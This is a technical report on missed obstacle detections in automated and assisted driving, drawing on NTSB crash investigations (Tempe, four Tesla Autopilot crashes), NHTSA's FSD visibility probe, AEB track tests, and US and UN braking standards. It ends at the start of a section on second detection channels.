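The team also concluded that driving policy errors affect safety more than missed hazards do. At the higher of two assumed policy failure rates, the chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was 1.2%, about twelve times the chance when one hazard in 1,000 was missed. However, this comparison depends on the values chosen for the two inputs, since one is a failure rate and the other a probability per hazard. The team calls its miss probabilities "likely very optimistic".

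### Do the three studies agree?

The junction and highway simulations both suggest that the duration and timing of a miss matter more than the number of missed frames. At the junction, permanent errors were more dangerous than the same amount of error in short bursts, and the outcome depended on which car was involved. On the highway, a single gap in detection was enough to delay braking until it was too late to prevent a collision. In Popov's model, the driving situation also matters, but the model's assumptions make it impossible to test the effect of duration.

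The number of errors still matters. In the junction study, the odds of a collision matched the baseline at an error probability of 5% but were 8.53 times the baseline at 50%. More frequent errors also make it more likely that one occurs at a critical moment.

None of the three studies shows how often dangerous gaps occur on real roads, because the researchers chose the errors or their probabilities. The simulation results are equally compatible with a gap longer than 0.4 s occurring in one of every 10,000 encounters with a vehicle ahead or in one of every million. If 27.3% of these gaps lead to a collision, the first rate means one collision in about 37,000 encounters and the second means one in about 3.7 million.

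When a real detector runs inside the simulator, researchers don't have to choose which errors to introduce. *Check Your Blind Spots* tested detectors on simulated images while a simple controller braked for the objects they reported. Each of five perception set-ups completed 465 runs, and between two and eight of them (0.4 to 1.7%) ended in a preventable collision. These rates still depend on the simulated images and the chosen routes. To measure how often long detection gaps occur on roads, researchers need recordings of real traffic in which they know the true position of every object, like the one that contained the 16-second miss.

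## What part have missed detections played in real crashes?

Crash investigators work back from a collision, using the vehicle's logs to reconstruct what the detector reported, what the software did with it and what the driver was doing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, examined five crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which a car under automated control drove into a person, a vehicle or a barrier. The automation did not brake in time in any of these crashes, but the NTSB did not name a missed obstacle in any of its five statements of probable cause.

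### Tempe: detected, but never understood

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental Uber system was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the system's own data:

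| Time before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
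| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The SUV was travelling at about 72 km/h, so the system first detected the woman roughly 110 m before the impact. It tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

Two design rules turned the wrong class into a wrong prediction. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no motion to project forward and treated her as stationary. The software also assigned a typical goal to some classes, but not to unknown objects. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, so even when her class stayed the same long enough to build up a history, her predicted path ran beside the SUV instead of across its front. Keeping the history would have helped, but software that consistently classified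 her as a car could still have predicted that she would stay in her lane.

This was a qualitative error, because the class was wrong, but it was not a simple miss. The detector would have passed for all 5.6 seconds if it had been scored only on whether it reported something in the right place. The Apollo simulations in the previous section, in which the software kept losing a pedestrian's identity, deliberately produced the same failure.

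### The second in which the car was not allowed to brake

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 s before impact. Uber's design then suppressed braking for one second while the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need.

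After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. It could not, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The braking limits suggest that the wrong prediction did more damage than the delay. Braking that builds up at 5 m/s² per second takes 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s². From 72 km/h, the SUV would have needed about 42 m to stop that way, a distance it covers in 2.1 s at that speed. The software first placed the woman partly in the SUV's lane 1.5 s before impact. By then, the SUV could not have stopped short of her within those limits, even without the delay.

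Braking without the delay could still have made the impact less severe. An immediate deceleration of 7 m/s², starting 1.2 s before impact, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h. With the limit on how fast braking could build up, it would have been around 50 km/h.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system prevented the collision in 17 of them, and the car hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These results are a best case because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

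The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down 6 s before impact and up again about 1 s before. The agency listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking cannot prevent the collision. The company also left Volvo's emergency braking on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 s before the original impact.

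### Four Tesla crashes

The other four crashes involved Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 (partial automation) system. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road at all times and take over whenever the system makes a mistake. The cars also had separate forward collision warning and AEB.

| Crash | Obstacle and impact speed | What the car's systems registered | Did the AEB design cover it? | What the driver did |
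|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Trailer of a lorry turning across the road, 119 km/h | No warning, no emergency braking | No, crossing traffic | Did not react |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Parked fire engine, 50 km/h | A stationary object, 0.49 s before impact | In principle, as a stopped vehicle | Did not react |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Crash attenuator (an impact-absorbing barrier), 114 km/h | No obstacle | No, not a vehicle | Did not react; a game was open on his phone |
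| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Trailer of a lorry crossing the road, 111 km/h | The lorry, inconsistently, by camera; no match with radar | No, crossing traffic at high speed | Did not react; hands not detected on the wheel for 7.7 s |

The drivers in Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach died.

In both the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, a lorry driver failed to give way and a Tesla passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) names the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause in Williston. It adds that Autopilot's design let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods.

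According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla said that the camera system in the Delray Beach crash did not consistently detect and track the lorry as it crossed. Emergency braking required camera and radar to agree on an object, and they never did. SMIRK, the demonstrator from the first section, has a similar rule.

Better detection alone might not have changed the outcome. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the warning or AEB for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speed. The agency notes that this was usual for systems on sale at the time of its report, which were designed to detect vehicles travelling along the same path as the car.

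There was also little time to stop. Security video shows another car passing in front of the lorry about 4 s before the crash, and the lorry began to cross after that. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 111 km/h needs 68 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.2 s without braking. A system designed for crossing traffic would therefore have needed to detect the trailer, confirm it and start braking in less than 1.8 s to stop the car in time.

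Autopilot's usual hands-off warning could not have alerted the driver either. At that speed, the first warning came after about 25 s without hands on the wheel, and the driver had switched on the steering function only 9.9 s before the crash.

The Culver City crash comes closest to the stopped-car case in earlier sections. The Tesla was following a vehicle that changed lanes to go around the fire engine. The Tesla stayed in its lane and accelerated. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), which summarises all four Tesla crashes, reports a collision warning 0.49 s before impact and no emergency braking.

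At 50 km/h, the car was then about 7 m from the fire engine. Even if it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit at about 35 km/h. The late detection therefore mattered more than the missing AEB response. The NTSB describes the AEB in a 2017 Tesla as meant to recognise stopped vehicles in the lane ahead. The Culver City car was a 2014 model, so its AEB may have differed.

In the Mountain View crash, the first error concerned lane markings. Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the paved wedge between a motorway and an exit, where the markings had worn away. The NTSB could not establish exactly why the car left its lane. Tesla's engineers thought the system had probably lost the lane line for a moment or followed a stronger line on the far side of the wedge.

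At 3.9 s before impact, Autopilot no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it sped up toward the driver's set speed of 121 km/h. It was correct that no vehicle was ahead, but there was a damaged barrier 114 m away. Braking at 7 m/s², the car could have stopped in about 55 m. With no obstacles on its list, the planner treated the road as clear and the car accelerated, as it does in the calculation by Salay's team.

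The NTSB concluded that the car's collision warning and AEB failed to detect the barrier, and that Tesla had not designed them to do so. Tesla later added a warning and avoidance function based on drivable space. Detecting drivable space differs from recognising vehicles because an obstacle of any shape can block the road.

### Were these crashes caused by missed obstacles?

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) surveyed fatal crashes of cars under automated control and concluded that failures to detect an obstacle's existence were the most common type of fault. They use this result to justify a second, simpler detection channel, which a later section covers. Their table has four entries, and the NTSB's findings support some better than others.

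- **The pedestrian.** The table attributes the crash to changing classifications that led the system to ignore her existence. The system did not ignore her existence. It tracked her until impact, and 1.5 s beforehand it planned a path around her. It ignored her motion.
- **The crash attenuator.** The table correctly lists it as undetected but leaves out that Tesla had not designed the system to detect such objects, and that a steering error had put the car on course to hit it.
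- **The two lorries.** These entries fit the evidence best. In Delray Beach, the camera system had an inconsistent view of a large vehicle directly in the car's path. But the table does not mention that AEB was not designed for crossing traffic.

Bansal and colleagues note under the table that its entries describe how each system responded and are not necessarily causes. They also suggest in the text that other fatal crashes, which they left out because no investigation reports were public, seem to follow the same pattern, but this remains a guess without those reports.

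A missed detection causes a crash only if the car would have braked had it detected the obstacle. For the barrier and the two lorries, engineers would have needed to change what the braking system was supposed to act on as well as improve its detection. Under SOTIF, these cases are gaps in the specification. If a team had retrained the network on more pictures of trailers without changing the braking rule, the same crash could have happened again.

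Drivers could also use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not designed it for. The owner's manual restricted it to roads without cross traffic, but the software allowed it on any road with adequate lane markings. The road in Delray Beach had 34 junctions and driveways within five miles. After Williston, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla replied that an operational design domain does not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them.

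The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, later took a position closer to the NTSB's. When it closed its own Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that the controls and warnings were, in certain circumstances, insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla had by then recalled every vehicle with Autopilot, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

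### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The largest current investigation of missed vehicles concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which relies on cameras alone. FSD steers, brakes and navigates on city streets and motorways, but the driver must supervise it. From mid-2021, Tesla stopped using radar and introduced software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

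NHTSA began examining this software in October 2024. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Six more incidents were awaiting analysis.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". NHTSA does not say how many of these additional crashes there were, or in how many FSD had tracked the vehicle ahead before losing it.

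The alleged defect is the failure to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. The missed vehicle is a separate error. In a fault tree, an AND gate would join the two, because the car hits the vehicle ahead only if the detector misses it and the driver gets no useful warning. The danger would be small if the errors were independent, but glare can cause both. It hides the vehicle ahead, and if the visibility check misjudges the glare, the driver isn't warned.

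Tesla started work on an improved check on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak defence of the update, since it implies no effect on the other six crashes and the update might not have prevented even those three.

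NHTSA also records Tesla's broader claim, made in an April 2025 earnings call, that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the updated system or which cars had it. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the case upgrade, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews.

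The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for much of what the earlier sections of this subject would call for:

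- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the visibility check, with their thresholds
- the time between the first sign of poor visibility, the system's recognition of it and the alert to the driver
- everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone
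- the reasons for a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The letter still refers to an "alleged defect". At that point NHTSA had neither found that a defect existed nor asked for a recall.

### Braking for nothing

NHTSA also asked Tesla about updates since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and asked whether those updates had changed the number of missed detections. This question concerns the threshold trade-off described in the first section.

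From late 2021, Tesla owners complained that their cars braked needlessly, slowing suddenly on open roads, often in sunshine with shadows across the lane. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 reported incidents among 695,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The cars typically slowed by 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds. Tesla's data partly matched the timing of its move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

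NHTSA identified no collisions, judged the hazard low and closed the case on 29 June 2026, while stating that the closure does not rule out a defect. The result agrees with the calculation by Oboril's team that a second of false braking does serious harm only if the car behind is following very closely. Drivers also limited the harm, usually by pressing the accelerator, whereas a driverless car would have to end the braking itself.

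The Uber and Tesla investigations concern different kinds of false braking. Uber added a delay to prevent false emergency manoeuvres at full strength, and that delay preceded a death. Tens of thousands of false slowdowns in Teslas led to no known collision, but most of those cars slowed for a moment and then continued. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that Uber's designers guarded against the lesser danger.

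A car that stops completely on a motorway is far more dangerous than one that slows. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two such cases from October 2025, which the news site Electrek uncovered. One Model 3 was stopped in a centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a lorry struck it and pushed it into another. The other was stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, when a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged and the speed was zero.

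Nobody outside Tesla and the regulator knows why the cars stopped. They may have detected a phantom obstacle, or the system may have worked as designed. In the software that the NTSB examined after Mountain View, Autopilot turned on the hazard lights and stopped in its lane if the driver ignored repeated warnings. In that case, an unresponsive driver would have caused the stop, without any perception error. The closed investigation does not help explain the stops, because it did not cover 2020 models, which both cars were, and the cars in its complaints did not come to a complete stop.

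### Redacted reports and missing rates

US manufacturers must report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was active within 30 seconds of impact. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) finds that Tesla accounts for about 85% of these reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. Tesla withholds the description of events in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no descriptions.

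Electrek identifies crashes by matching the details that are not blacked out, such as the city, time and model, with police accounts and local news. This can show that driver assistance was on, but not what it detected. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed*, describes a recent example in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. The car may have lost its lane, as in Mountain View, or the driver may have steered it across the median. Because the description of the crash is blacked out, the case cannot count as evidence of any kind of perception error.

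A full investigation can establish the causal chain behind a crash, but not how often such a chain occurs. In Tempe, the logs recorded each change of class, the prediction that followed and the one-second period without braking, so engineers could say which rules to change. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. One death in 50,000 drives is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. Even that range is biased, because people began to study the route only after somebody died on it.

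Tesla's totals have the opposite problem, because they cover thousands of crashes but lack the matching mileage. Lambert grants that Tesla's systems probably drive more miles than any other manufacturer's, so the high count alone does not show that they are more dangerous. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would make it possible to calculate a crash rate. Calculating a miss rate would also require counting the times the cameras lost the car ahead but the driver braked in time, which never appear in crash reports.

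## How reliably do production cars brake for obstacles in tests, and what do rules require?

On a test track, engineers can count every approach to an obstacle, including those that end without a crash and so never appear in crash reports. In recent tests at 40 km/h, four current cars nearly always stopped for a pedestrian dummy by day but hit it in about two out of five runs at night. A US safety standard due in 2029 includes tests in the dark, but in November 2026 the regulator proposed postponing the standard to 2031.

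### What a track test measures

The pedestrian test in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 is typical. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the car approaches at a constant speed, and the measured part of the run begins four seconds before the expected collision, or 67 m away at 60 km/h. A moving platform carries a dummy with swinging legs across the road at 5 km/h. The driver releases the accelerator once the car warns or brakes, and does not press the brake pedal. The car fails if it touches the dummy.

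A run tests the whole chain from sensor to brakes, so a collision need not mean that the detector missed the dummy. The impact speed can indicate how late the car braked. For example, if a car travelling at 40 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² and loses 40% of its speed before it hits the dummy, it started braking about 0.3 s too late to stop. The detector may have found the dummy late, the confirmation rule may have taken too long, or the designers may have delayed braking to avoid false alarms.

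A car that does not slow at all is more likely to have missed the dummy, but it could also have detected the dummy and rejected it, as SMIRK did with the construction worker. Engineers need the car's internal logs to tell these cases apart. A car can also pass the test even if its detector missed the dummy in many images, because a tracker can compensate for the misses.

News reports often describe a failure to avoid a collision as a failure to detect the obstacle. The American Automobile Association's (AAA) *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) describes tests of a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3 from the 2024 and 2025 model years. At night, the cars avoided the pedestrian dummy in 60% of runs, up from 0% for the cars in AAA's 2019 tests. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night*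 (2025) reported that the systems "failed to detect" the dummy about 40% of the time. But AAA's percentage counts avoided impacts, so the other 40% can include runs in which the car detected the dummy and braked too late.

### Reflective clothing at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, tested whether clothing that helps drivers notice pedestrians also helps AEB. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which three 2023 car models drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, like a road worker's. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the federally recommended 20 lux.

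The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 hit it in 88%, and the Subaru Forester hit it once. The table gives the average reduction in speed with low beams.

| Car and added light | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
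| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forester, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The column for reflective strips is the clearest evidence. At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84% for a dummy in black but did not slow when strips were added to the same dummy, so darkness alone cannot explain the failure. IIHS does not know why the strips had this effect, although the study's author, David Kidd, thinks their movement probably confused the sensors. AAA found a similar spread with the high-visibility clothing that US road workers wear. By day, its four cars avoided the dummy in 95% of runs. At night, the responses ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

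Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Those between the CX-5's results for white clothing (38, 33 and 32%) could easily be due to chance. The same average can also come from a mix of full stops and runs with no braking, or from a car that always brakes a little late, and these patterns would point to different faults.

Before 2024, IIHS rated night-time pedestrian braking separately. It rated the Forester "superior", the top rating, and the CR-V "advanced", the next rating mentioned in the study. It had not rated the CX-5 at night. The dummies in the standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so buyers could not tell from the CR-V's rating how it would respond to reflective clothing. Headlights also affected braking on the unlit road, where the CR-V did not slow for the dummy in black when using low beams but lost 40% of its speed when using high beams.

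### Crashes on real roads

Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes of all severities by 27%. However, its effect is negligible on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

These figures do not give miss rates. The 73% of pedestrian crashes that remain after a 27% reduction can include those in which the car braked from 50 km/h but still hit someone at 15 km/h, and those at speeds or in manoeuvres the system does not cover. The night-time result comes from older cars and is consistent with AAA's 0% for 2019. Newer cars may do better, but a 60% success rate at 40 km/h on a flat, dry track gives little idea of how much better on roads where people drive faster.

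### What FMVSS 127 requires

The standard covers cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kg. It requires AEB to work from 10 to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and from 10 to 73 km/h for pedestrians. The track tests cover a narrower range of speeds, and the car must avoid contact in every test.

| Obstacle | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
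| Car travelling at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car ahead that brakes | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead of the car | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

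The standard's daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, and its dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. In the dark, the car has to pass with low beams and separately with high beams. Testers do not run the tests in rain or fog, with dirty sensors, or toward a low sun. The standard therefore leaves out glare and airborne dust, which feature in the federal investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. It also has no night test with a vehicle ahead.

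The child test leaves the system the least time to react. Given the dimensions in the standard, the parked cars can hide the dummy until about 1.7 s before a car at 50 km/h would hit it. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² must start braking about 1 s before the projected impact to stop in time. That leaves about 0.7 s to detect the dummy, predict its path and apply the brakes. At ten images a second, the system gets six or seven images, so a rule that requires six detections would allow at most one miss.

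Two further tests check for false braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and then between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. AEB must not add 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's own braking. A system that brakes for any large metal object would fail these tests, but they do not include shadows across the lane, which many Tesla owners described in their complaints about needless braking. A car could therefore pass both tests and still often brake needlessly on the road.

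The standard also requires a warning light when the system detects a malfunction, including a blocked sensor. A network that misses a pedestrian through a clean lens has not malfunctioned in this sense, so the light would normally stay off.

### The proposal to wait until 2031

Congress ordered the standard in November 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers get another year.

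On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, to September 2031 and September 2032. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the extension is only proposed, and the 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the change. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the Department of Transportation had told a federal appeals court in March that it was preparing the proposal, and a legal challenge to the standard is on hold.

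NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the reason was that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cites preliminary tests of 2025 models under its New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for buyers. The cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell from it whether most cars narrowly fail or a few fail badly. NHTSA (2025) also postponed the programme's own pedestrian AEB ratings by a year from the 2026 model year.

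The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, and will accept comments for 60 days after publication. Tuning cars to pass the night tests could increase false braking because of the threshold trade-off described in the first section, and the two daylight tests would not measure the size of that increase.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that manufacturers already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It cites NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save hundreds of lives a year, and finds the delay odd because the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

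The 90% figure is weaker support than it sounds, because "some form of AEB" can include very limited systems. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes the voluntary agreement under which 20 manufacturers made AEB nearly universal. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, and it does not have to detect pedestrians. The Forester's results are better evidence for the group's case, since they show that a 2023 car could handle a dark road at 40 km/h. But FMVSS 127 requires the same at 60 km/h, where stopping takes 2.25 times the distance and the headlights reach no farther.

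### How UN Regulation 152 compares

Many countries outside the United States use UN Regulation 152. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reproduces the regulation's text. The draft would apply the current version to new models from November 2027.

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian dummy | Adult or child, crossing, standing or walking ahead | Child crossing in full view |
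| Top test speed, pedestrian | 65 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Top test speed, stopped car | 80 km/h (100 km/h if the driver also brakes) | 60 km/h |
| Allowed impact with a crossing pedestrian from 60 km/h | None | 35 km/h |
| Tests in the dark | Yes, with an adult dummy | No |
| False braking | Two track tests with a limit of 0.25 g | Assessment of the design against listed scenarios |
| Cyclists | No test | Cyclist crossing at 15 km/h |

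The UN regulation requires a passenger car to avoid hitting a pedestrian only at speeds up to about 40 km/h. For a car travelling at 60 km/h, it allows an impact at up to 35 km/h, which is fast enough to injure a pedestrian seriously. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² could therefore start braking 0.4 s too late to stop and still meet the requirement.

The regulation's performance limits also apply only in easy conditions. The light must be good, the pedestrian must have a human silhouette and move like a person, and a car ahead must not have an unusual shape or an unusually weak radar echo. These conditions exclude many of the objects that a learned detector is likely to miss throughout an approach. Outside them, the system must not switch off or change its behaviour unreasonably, but the regulation does not limit the impact speed.

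The UN regulation is stricter than FMVSS 127 about failed runs. It requires the manufacturer and the testing organisation to find and record the root cause, which should show whether the detector missed the target or a later step failed. FMVSS 127 tests only whether the car makes contact. A UN working group planned to discuss in January 2026 how to improve AEB reliability, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2026).

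### What a few passed runs can prove

The UN pedestrian test for a passenger car uses three speeds and two loads, with two runs of each combination, or twelve runs in all. Testers may repeat a failed run once, but no more than 10% of all runs may fail. One failure in thirteen runs is acceptable and two in fourteen are not. If f is the chance of failing any one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of passing is:

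P(pass) = (1 − f)¹² × (1 + 12f)

| Chance of failing a run | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 62% |
| 1 in 5 | 23% |

The test usually rejects a car that fails one run in five. It can hardly distinguish a car that fails once in 100 runs from one that fails once in 1,000, though the first would hit ten times as many people. (An unexplained failure allows the testers to try other speeds, which improves the odds of catching a bad system somewhat.)

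Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its car misses a pedestrian in no more than one in 1,000 encounters. If the car completes n test runs without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, twelve with 22%, and a hundred with 3%. Showing a rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 such runs. At ten minutes a run, that is about 500 hours on the track for a single type of encounter, and if one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740 runs.

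Even 2,995 clean runs would show only that the car reliably brakes for one dummy if every run used the same dummy in the same clothes. The CX-5 slowed substantially for a figure in black under good lighting but never for one with reflective strips, and no number of runs with the figure in black would have revealed that failure. To put an upper bound on the share of pedestrians whom a car misses for the whole approach, testers have to vary the pedestrian. With time for only 100 runs, they would learn more from 100 outfits chosen at random from what people wear on the road, one run each, than from 100 runs with a black shirt and blue trousers.

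## Can a second channel or a run-time monitor catch a missed obstacle?

A second channel, a separate path from sensor to detection decision, can catch an obstacle the main detector misses if it does not miss the same obstacle. A run-time monitor, which checks the detector during operation, needs separate evidence that an obstacle is there, because a miss leaves no output to check. Monitors that get this evidence from lidar have done well in limited tests. Monitors that predict misses from the detector's internal signals are much weaker, and the best-documented one must raise an alarm most of the time to catch 90% of misses.

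A run-time monitor cannot rely on the detector's confidence scores to catch a missed obstacle. Yatbaz and colleagues tried treating low scores as a warning that the lidar detector CenterPoint had missed a road user. Given one frame with a miss and one without, this method identified the frame with the miss only 44% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and one of those objects usually scores high.

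### What a second channel gains

Suppose channels A and B each miss 1 obstacle in 100. The chance that both miss the same obstacle is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

If the channels are independent, the last factor is B's overall miss rate, and both channels miss 1 obstacle in 10,000. If B instead misses a tenth of the obstacles that A misses, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times as high even though each channel's own miss rate is unchanged.

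Engineers can measure the overlap by testing B on the obstacles that A missed. In 10,000 encounters, A misses about 100 obstacles. B should miss about one of these if the channels are independent, and about ten if B shares a tenth of A's misses. The test requires a separate record of where the obstacles were.

A second channel reduces misses only if the vehicle brakes when either channel reports an obstacle. But two channels that each produce one false alarm an hour then cause nearly two an hour. If the vehicle brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, false alarms become rare, but two independent channels that each miss 1 in 100 obstacles make it fail to brake for almost 2 in 100. SMIRK and the Tesla in the Delray Beach crash both required camera and radar to agree, so the second sensor made a failure to brake more likely.

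### A freight train with six channels

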